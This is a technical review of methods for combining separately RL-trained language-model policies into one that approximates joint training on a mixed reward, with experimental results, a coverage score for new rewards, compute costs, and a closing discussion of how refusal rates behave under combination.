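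Shi and colleagues prove that, with the usual KL penalty, for some networks and rewards no weighted average of the separate policies' parameters gives the optimal policy for the combined reward. Even when some average does, its weights may differ from the weights on the rewards. One of their examples uses attention, the operation that sets how strongly each token influences another. Attention depends on the product of two matrices, so reversing the sign of both leaves a network's behaviour unchanged. But averaging the original network equally with the reversed one sets both matrices to zero, so the averaged network can no longer give some tokens more weight than others.

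Such a reversal is possible, but policies trained briefly from one reference are unlikely to differ by one. If they differ only in a final linear layer, averaging their parameters is the same as averaging their logits, which gives the token-by-token product. Small changes elsewhere in a network also affect its logits almost linearly, so averaging parameters should work reasonably well while the policies stay close together. Liu and colleagues found that averaging the parameters of the trained and reference models worked, with some loss of performance. Shi and colleagues tried extreme weights of 5 and −4 on two policies. The model with averaged parameters repeated a single word, while generating from the combined probabilities still produced sentences.

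*Bone Soups* (2025) tries to improve averaging by training each model on a mixture of the rewards instead of a single reward. It then calculates how to weight the models in the average. This loses some of the convenience of separate training, because every model depends on the whole set of rewards.

### Measuring the match with a jointly trained policy

Hamidieh and colleagues wanted to predict what reinforcement learning would produce, so they compared almost every combination with a policy trained on the same reward. They trained most of their policies from Qwen3-0.6B with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of added parameters and keeps the original ones fixed.

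Their largest experiments use 20 rewards that a program can compute, such as vocabulary diversity or the share of verbs. They trained one set of 20 policies with GRPO and another with DPO on fixed pairs of responses generated by the reference model. They then formed 32 combined rewards, each mixing between 2 and 16 of the originals, with weights ranging from equal to heavily concentrated on one reward. For each combined reward, they trained a new policy, the jointly trained policy π_joint, with the same method and settings.

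Other sets of policies were trained on learned reward models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). One set used four general-purpose reward models, and another used separate rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The researchers report two measures. Write R(π) for a policy's average combined reward. The first measure is the share of the joint policy's gain that another policy achieves:

recovery = [ R(π) − R(π_ref) ] / [ R(π_joint) − R(π_ref) ]

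If the reference scores 0.2, the joint policy 1.2 and the combination 1.1, the recovery is 0.9. A recovery above 1 means the combination scored higher than the joint policy. The reward error is the absolute difference between the recovery and 1.

The second measure compares distributions:

relative KL = KL(π_joint || π) / KL(π_joint || π_ref)

The researchers used this same distance, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for the reference, to compare the token-by-token and full-response products. They compute both divergences token by token along responses that the joint policy generates. This covers all the next-token probabilities on that text, but it is not very sensitive to rare failures. If the combination gives a harmful token a probability of 0.001 where the joint policy gives it zero, the divergence at that position rises by only about 0.001. The calculation also leaves out text that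 only the combination would write.

They also trained some joint policies a second time with a different random seed or prompt order. Two runs on the same reward don't give identical policies, so the difference between them shows how accurate a prediction could reasonably be.

### Results on combined rewards

With learned reward models, the combined policies had a median recovery of 0.78 to 1.08. With programmatic rewards, recovery was too low until Hamidieh and colleagues rescaled the log-ratios to make up for the reward scales that GRPO and DPO discard. After rescaling, the median recovery was 0.83 to 1.00. The table gives the median reward errors and the distances from the joint policies. "Known weights" define the combined reward, and "fitted weights" come from a regression on sample responses.

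| Rewards and training method | Combined rewards | Reward error, known weights | Reward error, fitted weights | Reward error, second joint run | Relative KL, known weights | Closer to the joint policy than the reference is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmatic, GRPO | 32 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 32 of 32 |
| Programmatic, DPO | 32 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 1.05 | 13 of 32 |
| Four reward models, PPO | 8 | 0.08 | 0.05 | – | 0.29 | 8 of 8 |
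| Helpfulness and harmlessness, PPO | 3 | 0.22 | 0.07 | – | 0.58 | 3 of 3 |

The second GRPO runs covered nine of the 32 combined rewards. On those nine, the combination and the second run had the same median reward error, although the second run had the smaller error on six. So the combination predicts reward nearly as well as repeating the training.

A combined policy has no single "correct" joint policy to match, because the result of joint training also depends on the training algorithm. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) notes that there are several ways to combine rewards in reinforcement learning. When Hamidieh and colleagues retrained six joint policies with a method that normalises each reward separately, the median reward error relative to the original joint run was 0.09.

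Matching the reward was not very difficult in the GRPO experiments, since the separate policy with the largest weight did about as well as the combination. The relative KL of 0.24 is stronger evidence of a close match. Without rescaling, recovery fell when a combination included more than two rewards. Rescaling closed most of the gap for four or more GRPO policies, but only about half of it for DPO policies.

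### Mathematics and tool calls

A single combined score can hide a poor trade-off between objectives, so Hamidieh and colleagues measured two behaviours separately in a test on mathematics problems. They trained one policy to give correct answers and another to keep its responses short, then combined them to match joint policies with three weightings. Each combination's accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the joint policy's, and its average length was within 15 tokens. The better single policy differed from the joint policy by up to 10 percentage points in accuracy and 88 tokens in length.

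When length had at least as much weight as correctness, the combined policy was also closer to the joint policy in relative KL than a second joint run was. Reward alone would have been a misleading measure of similarity here, because most of the available gain came from shorter responses. The policy trained only for length recovered most of that gain but solved fewer problems.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for short reasoning before the call. They tested four weights on the second reward, from 0.25 to 4. Without rescaling, the combined policy recovered all of the joint policy's gain at the three larger weights. But its relative KL grew with the weight, and at the two largest weights it reasoned more briefly than the joint policy. This extra brevity does not change the score, because the second reward is 1 for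 any reasoning of 1 to 168 words. The researchers also tested a version that normalised the weights to sum to one and rescaled the log-ratios. It recovered less reward as the weight grew, but stayed closer to the joint policy than either single policy did. Developers therefore have to choose whether to match the joint policy more closely in reward or in behaviour.

The researchers also tried to train a policy jointly for correct calls and a required output format. The joint policy did not learn the format within 100 steps, although a policy trained on the format reward alone did, so they did not use the joint runs as targets. Leaving them out makes sense when the aim is to predict joint training. But for a developer who wants both properties, the joint policy would be a poor standard here, and separate training might have an advantage.

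### Why the DPO policies were an exception

With DPO, the combined policies matched the joint policies' rewards about as well as a second run did. However, their next-token probabilities were closer to the joint policies' than the untrained reference model's were for only 13 of 32 combined rewards. For the typical combined reward, the reference model's probabilities were slightly closer.

Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that training offline, on fixed responses, may be responsible. DPO adjusts the relative probabilities of the responses in its data. The policy's log-ratios on other text depend on how the network generalises, and nothing in the training makes separate policies generalise consistently. The GRPO and PPO policies, by contrast, are trained on text similar to what they later generate. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate it, because the DPO and GRPO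 policies also differ in the amount of data, the number of passes through it and the strength of the KL penalty. If two DPO runs on the same reward also produce very different policies, the problem is DPO's reproducibility rather than the combination rule.

### Predicting the result for a new reward

So far the new reward has been a known mixture of old ones. A developer may instead have a reward that no one has trained on and that is not a weighted sum of the existing rewards. Hamidieh and colleagues choose the weights in this case by regression. They collect several responses to each of a few hundred prompts, score them with the new reward, and compute each existing policy's log-ratio φ_k on them. They then subtract each prompt's average from every quantity, which removes the unknown normalising constants. With r̃ and φ̃_k for the results, they look for the weights w_k that minimise

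Σ ( r̃ − β Σ_k w_k φ̃_k )² + c · Σ_k w_k²

where the outer sum in the first term runs over the sampled responses. The second term, with a small constant c, discourages extreme weights when several policies have similar log-ratios. In effect, the regression approximates the new reward by a weighted sum of implicit rewards, so it needs the old policies but not the rewards that produced them. If β is unknown, the weights absorb it.

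For programmatic rewards, about 100 prompts with four responses each gave nearly the same weights as the full set of 323 prompts. With 25 prompts, recovery fell by 0.18 for the DPO policies and 0.26 for the GRPO policies.

The same regression produces the coverage score, which uses responses that played no part in fitting the weights:

coverage = 1 − Σ ( r̃ − β Σ_k w_k φ̃_k )² / Σ r̃²

A score of 1 means the log-ratios predict the new reward perfectly, and a score of 0 means they predict it no better than each prompt's average does. The separate responses are needed because a regression with enough policies can fit a small sample exactly by chance.

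*Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used a similar idea to adapt a model to one person. It compares a small model's probabilities with and without an instruction, for example to act as an emotional assistant, and treats the log-ratio as a reward for that quality, so it doesn't have to train a policy for each one. From a few dozen comparisons by one user, it gives each quality a weight proportional to the total difference in log-ratio between the preferred and rejected responses. This takes less computation than regression but ignores overlap, so two nearly identical qualities each get full weight and their shared effect is counted twice. With 50 comparisons, the method predicted a user's choices with 70% accuracy, better than a reward model trained on 500. This tests how well the method models preferences from little data, but not how closely the combination matches a policy trained on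 the same reward.

### When the coverage score gives a useful warning

To test the score, Hamidieh and colleagues removed one policy at a time from each of three sets and predicted it from the others: the 20 GRPO policies, the 20 DPO policies, and ten PPO policies trained on varied public reward models. The table gives the median results.

| Set | Coverage | Recovery | Relative KL | Closer than the reference |
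|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | High | 0.55 | 0.47 | 9 of 9 |
| GRPO | Low | 0.22 | 1.04 | 5 of 11 |
| DPO | High | 0.69 | 1.28 | 3 of 9 |
| DPO | Low | 0.29 | 2.01 | 0 of 11 |
| Varied reward models, PPO | High | 0.60 | 0.64 | 4 of 5 |
| Varied reward models, PPO | Low | 0.43 | 0.99 | 3 of 5 |

The researchers count a prediction as a failure if it recovers less than half of the gain and is no closer to the held-out policy than the reference is. Of the 23 predictions with high coverage, 3 failed, all with DPO, compared with 15 of the 27 with low coverage.

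The standard is lenient because a prediction passes if it does well on either measure. By distance alone, 16 of the 23 high-coverage predictions and 8 of the 27 others were closer than the reference. Even with high coverage, the median recovery was only 0.55 to 0.69, well below the figures for known mixtures.

The same score can also mean different things for different sets of policies. The cut-off of 0.3 for the programmatic rewards came from an earlier test of the same policies. For the ten PPO policies, the researchers used a variant of the score whose values all fell below 0.3, so they split that set at the median. With the four general-purpose reward models, coverage was close to zero, yet the combinations recovered 0.56 to 0.83 of the gain. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to agreement among the reward models. Training a policy on one of them probably raises its scores on the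 others, even if the log-ratios don't track small differences between individual responses.

Making the combination stronger doesn't easily make up for low coverage. For the GRPO policies, increasing the overall strength from 0.5 to 2 raised median recovery from 0.18 to 0.64 when coverage was high, but only to 0.26 when it was low. More strength moves the policy further in the directions that the existing policies supply, but it can't add a missing direction.

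For the ten varied reward models, the fitted combination recovered a median of 0.56. Using only the policy with the largest weight gave 0.44, and equal weights gave 0.50, so the regression added only a little reward over a plain average. Sampling 16 responses from the reference model and choosing the one with the highest new reward gave 0.60, but this method requires running the reward model on all 16 responses each time.

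### Small reward models in place of a large one

Reinforcement learning with a large reward model takes a lot of compute, because the model must score every response the policy generates in training. Hamidieh and colleagues tried to predict the effect of training on a reward model with 8 billion parameters. They combined five policies trained on smaller reward models from the same family (0.6 to 4 billion parameters), and needed the large model only to score the responses for the regression. The combination recovered all of the reward gain. On 325 of 347 prompts, it was also closer to the joint policy than a second run on the large reward model was.

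Much of this success is due to the similarity of the reward models. All the models in the family were trained on the same preference data, and the best of the smaller ones explained 84% of the variation in the large one's scores. The regression put most of its weight on one policy. That policy achieved most of the reward gain by itself, but it was further from the target policy than the combination was.

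When the researchers instead used nine policies trained on other groups' reward models, recovery fell to 0.60 and the relative KL was 0.83. Combining these policies did help, since each was further from the target than the reference was, but choosing the best of 16 responses recovered more (0.70). Combining all 14 policies recovered 0.88, less than the best single policy did. Adding policies can therefore make a prediction worse, presumably because the regression has to estimate more weights and gives some weight to unhelpful policies. All these figures are for a single target reward model.

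Combining policies reduces calls to the large reward model but requires training the separate policies first. It makes sense for a developer who already has those policies or expects to test many rewards.

### Log-ratios vary less than rewards

Combinations sometimes work for new rewards because different training runs change a policy in overlapping ways. To measure the overlap, Hamidieh and colleagues put the log-ratios of the 20 GRPO policies on a common set of responses into a table, with a column for each policy, and found its principal directions, the independent patterns that account for most of the variation. If p_i is the share of the variance along direction i, the effective rank is

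exp( −Σ_i p_i log p_i )

Twenty equally important directions give an effective rank of 20. Two directions with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4, because the second hardly matters.

The log-ratios had about half the effective rank of the rewards, but the changes to the networks' parameters were nearly independent of one another. Quite different parameter changes can therefore have similar effects on a network's output, so comparing parameters would not show which policies can replace one another.

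The ten policies trained on varied reward models showed the same pattern. For a typical policy, the other nine policies' log-ratios explained 88% of the variation in its log-ratio, while the other nine rewards explained 50% of the variation in its reward.

Those effective ranks were measured on the reference model's responses. The pattern is weaker on the trained policies' own responses, which are the ones that show what a policy does in use. There, the effective ranks for the ten varied reward models were closer, at 6.09 for the log-ratios and 8.00 for the rewards. With the four general-purpose reward models, the log-ratios had the lower rank only on the reference model's responses.

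Hamidieh and colleagues offer several explanations. Reinforcement learning may push a model in certain directions regardless of the reward, the reference model may have only a few behaviours that are easy to amplify, or different rewards may favour some of the same useful behaviours. The first explanation would make a good match less impressive. If every training run makes the model more repetitive, for example, a combined policy will be more repetitive too, without capturing anything specific to the new reward.

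Even if a suitable combination exists, a developer has to find it without seeing the target policy. For two of the ten held-out policies, a combination of the other policies' log-ratios closely matched the policy's own, but weights fitted from the reward recovered only 0.43 and 0.57 of the gain. In a test on image generators, combining twelve models reproduced more than half of a thirteenth's reward gain in 9 of 13 cases. However, the researchers had fitted the weights to the thirteenth model itself, so the test doesn't show whether a developer could find them without it.

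### Running several models at once

Combining probabilities reduces training but takes more computation each time the model generates text. Liu and colleagues report that using two models doubles decoding time and memory. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) contrasts this with joint training, which needs a separate run for every set of weights. Separate training needs only one run per reward, but generating each token then requires running every policy, plus the reference policy unless the weights sum to one.

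Sharing most of the network reduces the burden. Shi and colleagues keep one copy of the base model and load a small adapter for each objective. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* goes further by giving each objective only a learned prefix, a short set of vectors placed before the prompt. The shared model processes all the versions in one batch, so each token takes about as long as with one policy. Memory and total computation still grow with the number of objectives.

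Another option is for the objectives to share every layer except the output layer. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025), a model with two output heads took 13% longer than a model with one (10.46 seconds versus 9.26) and needed 7% more memory (15.61 gigabytes versus 14.57). But because the heads share their internal layers, they are not independently trained policies like those the product rule combines.

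A developer can also use the combination only to choose the weights, and then train one policy for deployment. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest training a single model to imitate the combination, and perhaps then continuing with reinforcement learning, but they have not tried it. *Which Preferences to Train On?* instead trains one policy that takes the desired weights as part of its prompt. That policy needs no combination at run time, but the developer must choose the set of rewards before training.

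### How far the results might extend

The comparisons of whole distributions use models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters and short training runs: 28 steps for the programmatic GRPO policies and 232 for the PPO ones. Shi and colleagues compare 7-billion-parameter models, but only by reward. Hamidieh and colleagues say they have not explored larger models or longer training. Longer training would move each policy further from the reference, which would tend to make the policies differ more.

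Responses were short as well. The test with programmatic rewards used 30 prompts and at most 96 new tokens, and the test with learned reward models allowed up to 512. The researchers found that token-by-token normalisation had little effect on reward, but they checked this on responses of at most 96 tokens. Since small errors accumulate along a response, a good match over 96 tokens is weak evidence about an agent that writes thousands.

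In every experiment, Hamidieh and colleagues trained the separate policies on the same kinds of prompt as the joint policy. They have not tested whether policies trained on different prompts combine as well, though different companies or teams would probably use different prompts. Nor have they tested whether a combination predicts side effects that the reward doesn't measure, such as the loss of an unrelated skill.

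### Whether safety training survives

None of these comparisons tests whether a safety property of one policy survives combination. The closest evidence comes from the helpfulness and harmlessness policies. About half of their training prompts were harmful requests, and on all three mixtures the combined policies were closer to the joint policies than the reference was. But the median relative KL, 0.58, was twice that of the four general-purpose reward models, and harmlessness was scored with the same reward model used to train the policy. Shi and colleagues combined three TÜLU models and found a toxic text rate of 0.01% with nearly equal weights, compared with 5%, 0% and 1.1% for the separate models. They had no jointly trained model for comparison, and a toxicity benchmark does not measure how a model responds to someone trying to get around its safeguards.

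A combined policy can closely match joint training and still give too many harmful answers. Suppose that, on a dangerous request, a policy trained for harmlessness refuses 99% of the time and a policy trained for helpfulness refuses 1% of the time. If refusing and complying are the only two responses, the equally weighted product of these policies refuses half the time. Raising the weight on harmlessness to 0.8 increases the refusal rate to about 94%, but the combined policy still gives six times as many harmful answers as the harmlessness policy alone. The exact joint optimum would do the same, because a weighted average of the rewards lets helpfulness compensate for harm. A developer who needs refusals to stay near 99% has to measure them directly on the combined policy, with prompts chosen to make it fail.
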